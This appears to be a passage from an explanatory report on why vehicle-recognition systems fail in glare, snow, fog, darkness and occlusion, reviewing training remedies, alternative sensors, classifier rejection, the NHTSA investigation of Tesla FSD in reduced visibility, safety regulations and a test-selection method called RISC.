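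In *LPLCv2*, Wojcik, Machoski and colleagues (2026) used a related method to train a network that grades how legible a number plate is. They adjusted the weight of each grade according to the network's recent errors. The paper states that grades with more errors get more weight, but its printed formula gives the grade with the most errors a weight of about 1 and the others up to 1.2. The network, a ResNet-50, reached an F1 of 89.5%, well above earlier results. But the researchers also expanded the training set from about 5,000 plates to more than 33,000, corrected some 1,800 labels and changed the learning rate, so this result does not show how much the weighting helped.

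### Simulated conditions

Augmentation alters training images automatically, for example by darkening them, adding noise or snowflakes, or covering part of a vehicle. It needs no new labels, but the benefit may not carry over from simulated conditions to real ones. In Lee and colleagues' study, training with mixed-in squares barely helped ConvNeXt, even on images with pasted objects.

A network can also convert images from one type of camera to another. Mehra and colleagues used one to turn colour images into artificial short-wave infrared images, then trained detectors on a mixture of one-fifth artificial and four-fifths real images. When tested on real infrared images, RF-DETR and YOLOv8x each scored about 0.9 points lower than when trained only on real ones. The artificial images therefore did little harm, but without a comparison to a detector trained on the real four-fifths alone, it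 is unclear whether they helped.

Simulated occlusion also harms training when it removes the evidence for a label. If a mask covers a car's badge but leaves the headlights visible, the network can learn to recognise the make from the headlights. If the mask covers both, the image keeps its label but shows nothing to support it, and the network learns to guess common makes.

### Learning from unlabelled video

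Filming a snowy road is much cheaper than drawing boxes around every vehicle in the video. In *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to use unlabelled footage from the Nordic Vehicle Dataset, which contains drone videos from northern Sweden with varying snow and cloud cover.

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar descriptions to two versions of the same thing. Li and colleagues changed the colours and sharpness of each frame without moving anything in it, then compared small patches of the two versions. For each patch, the loss is:

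loss = −ln [e^(s/τ) / sum over other patches of e^(s′/τ)]

Here s is the similarity between the descriptions of a patch's two versions, s′ is its similarity to a different patch, and τ sets how strongly the closest matches count. The loss falls when the network produces similar descriptions of a patch despite changes in colour and sharpness, and different descriptions of other patches. Li and colleagues used patches rather than whole frames because a vehicle fills a tiny part of a drone image.

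They then combined this network with the feature-extracting layers (the backbone) of YOLO11n, which had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. They kept the weights of both fixed and trained only the remaining layers on three labelled videos. They used a fourth video for validation and a fifth, from a different place and date, for testing. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Feature extractor | mAP50 | Standard deviation |
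|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n, every layer fine-tuned | 46.6 | 2.0 |
| Unlabelled snow video only, frozen | 42.4 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary photographs only, frozen | 55.4 | 3.8 |
| Both, frozen | 58.2 | 2.1 |

The full method gained 11.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but 8.8 of those came from freezing the pretrained layers, which needs no unlabelled video. Adding the video contributed the other 2.8 points, about the size of the uncertainty from three runs. Across five ways of dividing the data, the full method gained an average of 2.2 points over freezing alone, and in one of the five it did worse. All the labelled videos show at least some snow, so the study measures detection in snow, not the gap between snow and clear weather.

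The detector must also run two backbones on every frame, which is a real burden on a drone's limited hardware. A larger transformer-based detector scored 79.4 on the dataset's original split, compared with 70.2 for Li and colleagues' method, but the larger detector needs more computing power.

### Adapting a pretrained model to thermal images

CLIP was trained mostly on colour photographs and is poor at matching thermal images with captions. *T-CLIP* keeps CLIP's original weights and adds small trainable matrices to its layers, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a 768-by-768 weight matrix, for example, LoRA can add the product of a 768-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-768 matrix, which together contain about 2% as many numbers. Because LoRA trains so few numbers, fine-tuning on a small thermal dataset is less likely to erase what CLIP learned earlier.

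The model has two such sets of matrices. The first was trained on captions about the whole scene, such as the weather and time of day, and the second on captions about hot and cold objects. The combined model gives the first set a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The table shows the percentage of thermal images for which each model picked the right caption, on three collections of mainly road scenes.

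| Test set | Original CLIP | Scene captions only | T-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 0.3 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| FLIR | 1.4 | 10.5 | 12.3 |
| FMB | 4.3 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

Most of the improvement came from adapting CLIP to thermal scenes. The second set of matrices added less than 2 points on two datasets and nothing on the third. On KAIST, which has 2,252 captions to choose from, the right caption was among T-CLIP's top 100 for 86% of images, compared with 18% for the original CLIP.

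Training took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. The captions are the weak point because a vision-language model wrote them from the matching colour photographs, without seeing the thermal images. They therefore describe probable rather than measured heat; a photograph does not show whether a parked car's engine is still hot. The test captions came from the same process, so part of the gain may reflect that model's writing style. None of these tests measured vehicle classification.

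### Short-wave infrared cameras

A different sensor can record information that a colour camera misses, but colour images gave better detection overall in Mehra and colleagues' tests. The difference was clearest under cloudy skies and nearly disappeared in snow.

To find out where infrared helps, they ran three sets of detectors on about 99,500 pairs of images. All three sets agreed that colour revealed more objects in 3.7% of the pairs and that infrared did in 1.7%. For 61.5% there was no clear winner, because each image showed something the other did not or the sets of detectors disagreed. The researchers then picked out 532 pairs in which infrared had a real advantage, and measured RF-DETR's recall on them:

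| Scene | Colour | Short-wave infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Glare on the windscreen | 33.2% | 72.0% |
| Water drops on the windscreen | 64.6% | 80.0% |
| Distant vehicles | 72.9% | 78.9% |
| Low contrast with the background | 76.3% | 80.6% |

The researchers chose these pairs because infrared had an advantage in them, so the table shows how large the benefit can be, not what to expect in every scene with glare. In low-contrast scenes, average precision for people rose from 13.8 to 29.8, a much larger improvement than for cars or trucks.

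The better camera can change within a single drive through a tunnel. At the entrance, the colour camera showed two vehicles and the infrared camera only one, because the other was in a dark area where colour and texture still distinguished it. Near the far end, sunlight overwhelmed the colour image, but both vehicles stayed visible in infrared. Outside the tunnel, the cameras worked equally well.

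Mehra, Riffard and colleagues tested two short-wave infrared cameras and a colour camera in a chamber with artificial fog and rain (*Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?*). In fog, YOLOv8 found 63% of the objects with the first infrared camera, 58% with the second and 59% with the colour camera. In rain, it found 77%, 98% and 100%, in the same order. The scene held only one car and one person, so these differences may not apply to traffic. Stretching the contrast of the first infrared camera's images had raised the share found in fog from 45% to that 63%, without any training.

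### Thermal cameras in fog

In *Evaluation of Commercial Forward-Looking Infrared Driver Assistance Technology*, written for California's transport department, Naddaf Shargh, Lee and colleagues (2025) mounted two thermal cameras and a colour camera side by side on a car. For each camera, the table shows what share of the vehicles that people could see in its own images were detected.

| Condition | FLIR (thermal) | InfiRay (thermal) | Colour |
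|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 48% | 26% |
| Cloudy day | 79% | 87% | 65% |
| Clear night | 73% | 39% | 31% |
| Foggy day | 72% | 58% | 41% |
| Foggy night | 78% | 53% | 32% |

On foggy nights, the FLIR camera's system found more than twice the share of vehicles that the colour system did. Fog cannot explain most of that difference, because the colour system did even worse on clear days. The two thermal cameras also used different detectors. FLIR's was a YOLOv7 network trained on thermal images, and InfiRay's was built into the camera. Some of the counts may include false alarms, since the colour system reported six cyclists on foggy nights in images that contained none.

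The number of vehicles people could see in the images is better evidence about the cameras themselves. In equal numbers of images from foggy nights, people counted 3,131 vehicles with FLIR and 2,059 with the colour camera. On foggy days, they counted fewer with FLIR (872) than in colour (1,060). The study concludes that thermal cameras also work in heavy snowfall, but its tables contain no results for snow.

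Eight tow-truck and snowplough drivers tried the thermal display. On average, they rated its usefulness at night at 3.6 out of 5 and its effect on safety at 2.75, and one called it a distraction. The cameras also must be mounted outside the cab, not behind the windscreen.

### Radar and lidar

Radar measures the distance and speed of objects from reflected radio waves, which pass through fog and darkness with little loss. Its images are too coarse to show a badge and contain no information about paint colour. Naddaf Shargh and colleagues note that radar also detects small or non-metallic objects poorly, and that ice or dirt can block the sensor. Lidar measures shape precisely and works at night because it supplies its own light, but rain and snow scatter its pulses.

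Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors. Suppose a camera misses 300 of 1,000 vehicles and a radar misses 200. If the misses are independent, both will miss only about 60 of the same vehicles. But if 150 are hidden behind trucks where neither sensor can detect them, both will miss at least those 150. Accepting every object that either sensor reports also means accepting the false alarms from both. Fusion doesn't remove the camera's weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues' camera-and-radar detector still did much worse in glare.

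### Refusing to answer

A system can also avoid errors by not classifying images that are too poor. One model, the gate, checks whether an image is good enough, and the classifier gives a result only if it is. Coverage is the share of images that get a result.

Number plates are a natural use for this. In Wojcik and colleagues' earlier tests, the best plate reader correctly read only 72% of plates graded "poor", compared with more than 90% of better ones. Wojcik, Lima and colleagues (2025) note in *LPLC* that plate readers are often confidently wrong when one or two characters are unclear, so their confidence is not a reliable guide. General image quality is not enough either, since a sharp picture can contain a plate too distant to read.

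An invented example shows how a gate affects the gap in error rates between daytime and infrared images. A classifier mislabels 2% of clear images and 30% of unclear ones. Unclear images make up 400 of the 8,000 daytime images and 800 of the 2,000 infrared images. A perfect gate rejects every unclear image and no others.

| | Error rate without gate | Coverage with gate | Error rate with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
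| Daytime | 3.4% | 95% | 2% |
| Infrared | 13.2% | 60% | 2% |
| All images | 5.4% | 88% | 2% |

The difference in error rates disappears, but the system now rejects 40% of infrared images and 5% of daytime ones. A police search for a particular make would therefore miss many more vehicles at night unless someone checked the rejected images.

A gate with the same weakness as the classifier helps least where errors are most common. Suppose it rejects 90% of unclear daytime images but only 25% of unclear infrared ones, because it too learned mostly from daytime images. The classifier then answers 90% of infrared images and still gets 11.3% of those wrong. Across all images, coverage is 94% and the error rate falls from 5.4% to 3.9%, so the overall figures don't show the high error rate on infrared.

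Real gates with different architectures can have the same weakness. Wojcik and colleagues trained ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and YOLO11m-cls to grade plates in the 2025 dataset, and all three did worst on "poor" plates, with F1 between 57% and 59%. These plates are the most important ones for a gate to catch, because people can still read them but software often misreads them.

Many systems have no separate gate and reject an image when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that this can widen the accuracy gap between groups of images even as average accuracy improves. Rejecting images worked better for models that were already equally accurate on every group without it.

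In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured how much coverage, the share of images answered, varies between groups under such thresholds. They tested three CLIP-style models on Waterbirds, which has bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, and NICO++, which shows everyday objects in six settings. They used the margin, the difference between the scores of the two most likely categories, as a confidence score. With a threshold set to answer about 80% of images, coverage of the worst group was 13 to 22 points below average on Waterbirds and 6 to 10 points below on NICO++. Using the top category's score alone cut the Waterbirds difference to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate on answered images by about 2 points. On NICO++ it raised the error rate by about 4 points and did not even out coverage for one of the models. No single confidence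 score was best on both datasets, so a city would have to check coverage on its own night and winter images.

Refusal also becomes less useful as images move further from the training set. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that refusal then stops picking out the easy inputs, and models become "over-confidently wrong". A stricter threshold can, in principle, protect the hardest group. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), which tested signals rather than photographs, calculated a safe threshold for each group and applied the strictest. This largely restored the promised error limit, but in one test coverage fell from 62% to 2%, partly because each group had only 200 examples for setting its threshold.

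A gate can also select a model for each image instead of rejecting the image. Reda and colleagues used brightness, blur, edge density and a measure of detail to pick either YOLO11 or RT-DETR. On artificially degraded KITTI images, this scored 0.5 to 4 points higher than the better of the two detectors alone. Only one detector runs per image, so the extra computation is small. However, each pair they tested included a detector that had not been fine-tuned on KITTI, so the gain from choosing between two fine-tuned detectors is unknown.

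### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of the errors | What can help |
|---|---|
| The condition or category is rare in training | More real images, or more weight on the existing ones |
| The sensor's images look unfamiliar | Fine-tuning, or pretraining adapted to that sensor |
| The network relies on a misleading background or occluder | Training images with varied backgrounds and realistic occluders |
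| The label is ambiguous or wrong | Clearer labelling rules and corrected labels |
| The camera did not record the necessary detail | Another sensor, another viewpoint or a later frame |

No training can remove errors with the last cause. For any set of images, there is a limit on accuracy:

highest possible accuracy = average over images of the probability of the most likely label, given the image

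Suppose two car models look identical in infrared once their badges fade, and 700 of 1,000 such images show model A and 300 show model B. A network does best by always predicting A, which is right 70% of the time. Training on more images of the same kind doesn't help, because they have the same 70:30 split. Giving model B's images three times the weight in training favors always predicting B, which lowers accuracy to 30%. Macro accuracy is 50% either way, so the weighting only moves the errors from model B to model A.

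The same limit applies to paint colour in infrared, a badge lost in headlight glare, a vehicle as warm as the road in a thermal image, and a car completely hidden by a truck. Radar might still detect a car lost in glare, but it could not read the badge. A later frame may show what an earlier one did not, if the system can wait for it.

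## What do these gaps mean for cars on the road, and who tests for them?

Most recognition errors on the road do no harm. A car that misclassifies a bus as a truck still brakes for it, and a detector that misses a vehicle in one video frame often finds it in the next. An error leads to a crash only if it lasts until the car can no longer stop, and the other sensors and any driver also miss the danger.

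### From a missed vehicle to a crash

Detections first go to a tracker, which links the boxes in successive frames into one moving object and predicts where it is heading. A tracker usually waits for several detections before it treats an object as real, so that the car does not brake for every reflection. Suppose it needs three detections in a row, and the detector finds the vehicle in each frame with an independent probability p:

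average wait in frames = (1 − p³) / ((1 − p) × p³)

The wait averages 3.7 frames at p = 0.9 and 14 frames at p = 0.5. At ten frames per second, the longer wait means a car travelling at 100 km/h covers an extra 29 metres before it starts to react.

Once the tracker has accepted an object, it can keep following it through short gaps in detection by predicting its position. That could compensate for a momentary dip in confidence like the one Vassilev and colleagues recorded near a stop sign, but it doesn't help with a vehicle that the detector never finds.

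Repeated frames make a complete miss very unlikely only if each frame is a fresh chance. Let m be the probability of missing the vehicle in the first frame, and r the probability of missing it again after a miss:

chance of missing it in all n frames = m × r^(n − 1)

With m = 20% and ten frames, the result depends almost entirely on r:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of missing all ten frames |
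|---|---|
| 20% (independent frames) | 0.00001% |
| 90% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 18.3% |

A classifier that misses a vehicle in bad conditions tends to keep missing it from one frame to the next, because the cause is still there. A white car continues to blend into the snow, and a low sun stays in front of the camera until the road bends. A faster camera helps little because the extra frames are nearly identical to the earlier ones.

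Another sensor can prevent the crash if it does not share the camera's weakness. Lower speed also helps, because a car at 50 km/h needs about a quarter of the braking distance it needs at 100 km/h, and its camera captures twice as many frames over the same stretch of road.

Unstable labels can matter even when the sensors work. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". With each switch it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

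### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The largest official inquiry into this kind of failure concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, and FSD relies on cameras alone. After four crashes, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 to find out whether FSD could detect and respond properly to reduced visibility, and whether there had been similar crashes.

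On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed that stage with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and opened an engineering analysis with a second document of the same title (2026). The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Investigators are also examining six more recent incidents.

The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that this software did not detect common conditions, such as glare and airborne material that obscures the view, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

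Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that some crashes may have gone unreported.

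NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility in the FSD investigation as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear". Its main examples are glare, fog and airborne dust. A footnote explains that a car may clear general rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights. Neither a finding against Tesla nor a closed case would therefore show how well FSD detects vehicles on an ordinary dark road.

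NHTSA asked how long each step takes, from when an obscured area comes into view until the system detects it, then until the alert, and then until the driver has control. Each delay leaves less room to brake. For example, a car might be travelling at 100 km/h towards a stopped vehicle that an attentive driver could see from 150 metres away. On dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7, braking takes 57 metres by the formula that Vassilev and colleagues used. At 100 km/h, the car covers the remaining 93 metres in 3.3 seconds. If a driver who was relying on the system needs 2 seconds to react, the software has 1.3 seconds to detect that its cameras are failing and sound the alarm.

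A more sensitive alarm would warn earlier but also give more false alarms. If the cameras fail dangerously in one minute out of 10,000, an alarm that catches 90% of these failures and goes off wrongly in one normal minute out of 1,000 produces about 11 false alarms for every correct one. Drivers soon learn to ignore such an alarm. NHTSA asked Tesla for counts of correct and false alerts, and for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

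Tesla's formal position is that the driver remains responsible. Its manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance" and that the driver must be ready to act at all times. Tesla's public statements have been bolder. NHTSA quotes a company post saying FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by chief executive Elon Musk saying it "can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. A driver who believes those posts has less reason to watch for the failures the manual warns about.

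NHTSA had not published a finding of a defect in the case by the autumn. In August, it gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's 24 questions, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The news site Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case would mean by September 2027, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

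### Excluding a condition

A manufacturer can also decide that its system will not drive in certain conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways, dry weather or speeds below 60 km/h. The limits of this domain protect people only if something detects that the car has crossed them, and some limits are much easier to detect than others.

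| Boundary | What can detect it |
|---|---|
| Road type or district | Satellite positioning and a map |
| Darkness | A clock or a light sensor |
| Forecast snow | Weather data, before the trip starts |
| Sudden fog, glare or a snow squall | The car's own sensors, within seconds |
| Dirt or ice on a lens | The affected camera, or a comparison with another sensor |

The last two rows pose the hardest problem, because the system has to judge the camera's view from the camera's own images. A vehicle can disappear from an image that still looks normal, as when a white car blends into snow. A second kind of sensor, such as radar, provides an independent check, because if it detects a vehicle ahead and the camera does not, one of them is wrong. NHTSA asked Tesla for all the material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood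 about the limits of cameras.

When the car detects the boundary, a driver-assistance system can hand control to the person behind the wheel. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it must slow down, pull over or stop by itself, and stopping in a traffic lane creates a new danger.

### What Tesla and Waymo say about night and winter

In September 2026, Tesla's driverless robotaxis ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in six cities in Texas and Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, expected round-the-clock service to begin in about a month.

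On 3 October, Musk announced that Tesla's Austin robotaxi service would run until 11 p.m. *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* (Potter) quotes him as writing that the main problem was to avoid hitting pets that barely show up after dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". The service had run until midnight when it opened in June 2025, as Popa (2026) notes in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*. That headline claims more than Musk did, since he gave no figure for how often the cars miss an animal. By 18 October closing time was back to midnight, according to *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi运营延至午夜* (DoNews, 2026), an automatically generated news brief.

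The shorter hours reduced night driving but did not eliminate it. In Austin the sun sets at about 5:30 p.m. in December, so a service that runs from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. operates in the dark for more than five hours a day, compared with about two in June. Late-night streets also have different traffic, so darkness may not have been the reason for the shorter hours.

Musk's proposed remedy is to have AI process the camera's photon counts, which he says gives ordinary cameras good vision in the dark (reported in IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026)). Tesla has also claimed that the method eliminates the loss from glare. Working from the sensor's raw values can preserve faint differences that normal image processing discards. But it cannot add light, so the photon noise of a dark scene remains, and it cannot recover detail that glare has washed out unless the camera also takes a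 shorter exposure. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's test results.

On 12 October, Musk promoted an update meant to detect animals at night and called the cars of Waymo, Tesla's robotaxi rival, "pet destroyers" (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*). IT之家 mentions that a Waymo killed a cat late one night in 2025 and that a Tesla robotaxi hit a dog in Austin that September. We can't tell from such incidents which system detects animals better without knowing how many miles each fleet drove in the dark.

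Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar and operate day and night. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the company's preparation for winter. Waymo treats snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from slush to ice, and says its software can tell these surfaces apart and adjust speed and braking to match. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. Waymo tests on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and sets guidelines for when cars may operate in each place.

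This is a better account of winter than a single "snowy" tag, but it includes no detection rates and no limit on snowfall or visibility. Waymo mentions "tens of thousands of miles" of driving in snow, compared with more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every half a million miles. Even if crashes were several times as frequent in snow, tens of thousands of miles would be too few to measure Waymo's crash rate in those conditions.

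### Crash records by light and weather

Companies must report to NHTSA certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and the reports have fields for lighting and weather. Much is redacted from the public versions, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how this limits what anyone outside the agency can learn. In the visibility investigation, one of Tesla's responses is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

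A count of crashes also needs a denominator:

crash rate in a condition = crashes in the condition / miles driven in the condition

In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by lighting or weather, so even a complete answer would not be enough to calculate FSD's crash rate in fog or at night.

Independent researchers have had to compare crash risks without full mileage data. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding (2024) compared the circumstances of about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with those of 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In most similar situations, automated vehicles were less likely to crash. At dawn and dusk, however, their odds of crashing were 5.25 times those of human-driven vehicles. Low sun and changing light could plausibly explain this, but so could when and where test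 fleets operate. The estimate is also based on few crashes, because twilight is short.

The evidence on ordinary cars is clearer for darkness. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, found in 2022 that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than similar cars without it. She found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting. These were older systems, and the result depends on braking as well as recognition, but it shows that a safety system can help on average and still do little in some conditions.

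### What the tests require

Among official tests, those for pedestrian braking come closest to scoring a condition separately. A rule that NHTSA issued in 2024 requires new cars to avoid hitting pedestrian dummies in daylight and in darkness, and most manufacturers must comply by September 2029. The dark tests cover both low and high beams and allow at most 0.2 lux of ambient light, about as much as a full moon gives.

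Under the same rule, testers do not run its tests in rain, snow or fog, or when a low sun is nearly straight ahead. One test has a child dummy run out from behind parked cars, but only in daylight, so no test combines darkness with occlusion, even though a camera then has the least light and the least time to detect a pedestrian.

European law has required automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists on all new cars since July 2026. The United Nations regulation behind it, No. 152, set its pedestrian braking requirement for light levels of at least 2,000 lux, which means daylight. The consumer programme Euro NCAP and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety both rate new cars, and both test pedestrian braking at night. Their ratings influence buyers, but a car with a poor rating can still be sold.

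ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera facing a low sun may work exactly as designed and still miss a truck. Under the standard, developers must look for such triggering conditions, test how the system responds, and reduce the risk by improving the system or restricting its use. They must also search for hazardous situations they have not yet thought of. The standard sets no minimum detection rate for night, snow or occlusion, so two companies can follow it and accept different drops in detection rate.

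Rules for automated driving focus on the limits of a system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive on motorways while the driver does something else. They must have ways to cope when weather shortens their detection range, such as slowing down, not switching on or handing over to the driver. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires the system to recognise when it is reaching the limits of its domain and to bring the vehicle to a safe state. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance and requires manufacturers to describe a system's boundaries and how it responds to them. None of the three sets a separate minimum score for recognising vehicles in snow or darkness.

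In Europe, FSD falls into the driver-assistance group. Popa reports that by early October 2026, six countries had accepted a Dutch approval, and a committee of EU member states was due to vote on 6 October on approval for the whole bloc. In New Jersey, legislators have proposed requiring two kinds of sensor besides cameras. Such a rule is easy to check, but it sets no standard for performance, so a car could comply and still detect vehicles poorly in snow.

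### Choosing the difficult images: RISC

Developers who want to test every condition have limited time to inspect images, and most images are easy. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026), who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, proposes Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, a procedure for choosing which images to inspect first. He asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, to list risky conditions for detecting pedestrians in German cities, then reviewed the list by hand and kept six conditions that simple software could recognise.

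Each slice gets a weight w, based on an engineer's judgement:

w ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Severity is the harm a miss could cause, exposure is how common the condition is, and detectability is how easily the system should cope with it. Overreliance is the risk that good average scores lead people to trust the system too much. An image's score is the sum of the weights of all the slices it belongs to. The method can add a term for signs of uncertainty or poor image quality.

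Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a European collection of road scenes, and selected the 200 with the highest scores. His published percentages convert into these counts:

| Slice | Weight | Images among the 1,000 | Images among the 200 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian close to or overlapping a vehicle (occlusion) | 0.23 | 122 | 122 |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 2 | 2 |
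| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 249 | 166 |
| Glare | 0.11 | 3 | 0 |
| Dense crowd | 0.08 | 26 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 100 | 21 |

He then ran YOLOv8n, a small detector, on the selected images and on 200 random ones. It missed at least one pedestrian in a risky condition in 98.5% of the selected images and 34.0% of the random ones.

Most of that difference arises because an image counts only if it belongs to at least one slice, and 634 of the 1,000 belong to none. A random set of 200 therefore contains about 73 images that could count, and 68 of them did, or roughly 93%. All 200 selected images could count, and 197 did, or 98.5%. RISC is good at finding images in the chosen slices, but the images it selected from those slices failed only slightly more often than randomly selected ones.

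The detector found 4.5% of the pedestrians in the random images and 12.7% in the selected ones. Its recall was higher on the supposedly harder images partly because a detector also supplied the tags for occlusion, small pedestrians and crowds. The occlusion slice includes an image only if the software found a person near a vehicle. It therefore leaves out images in which pedestrians are so well hidden that the software finds nobody, although these are the most dangerous cases. Hüger warns that the tags may share the detector's failures. Tags from human annotators or from lidar would avoid much of this problem.

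Glare and blur received low weights partly because they were rare in these 1,000 images. But a condition can be rare in a dataset because it was seldom recorded, and then it needs more attention. How often each condition occurs should be measured on the roads where the system will drive.

RISC requires developers to report how well each slice is covered alongside the results, and to state where the evidence is thin. With two night images and no glare images, the selected set cannot support any claim about either condition, however well the detector does on the rest. RISC sets no pass mark, and it does not estimate how often a car will fail on the road, because the selected images deliberately overrepresent risky scenes. Hüger presents it as support for a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, not as a replacement for one. A test team could use RISC to decide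 which images to inspect and which conditions to record next, but would need a separate representative sample to estimate failure rates.
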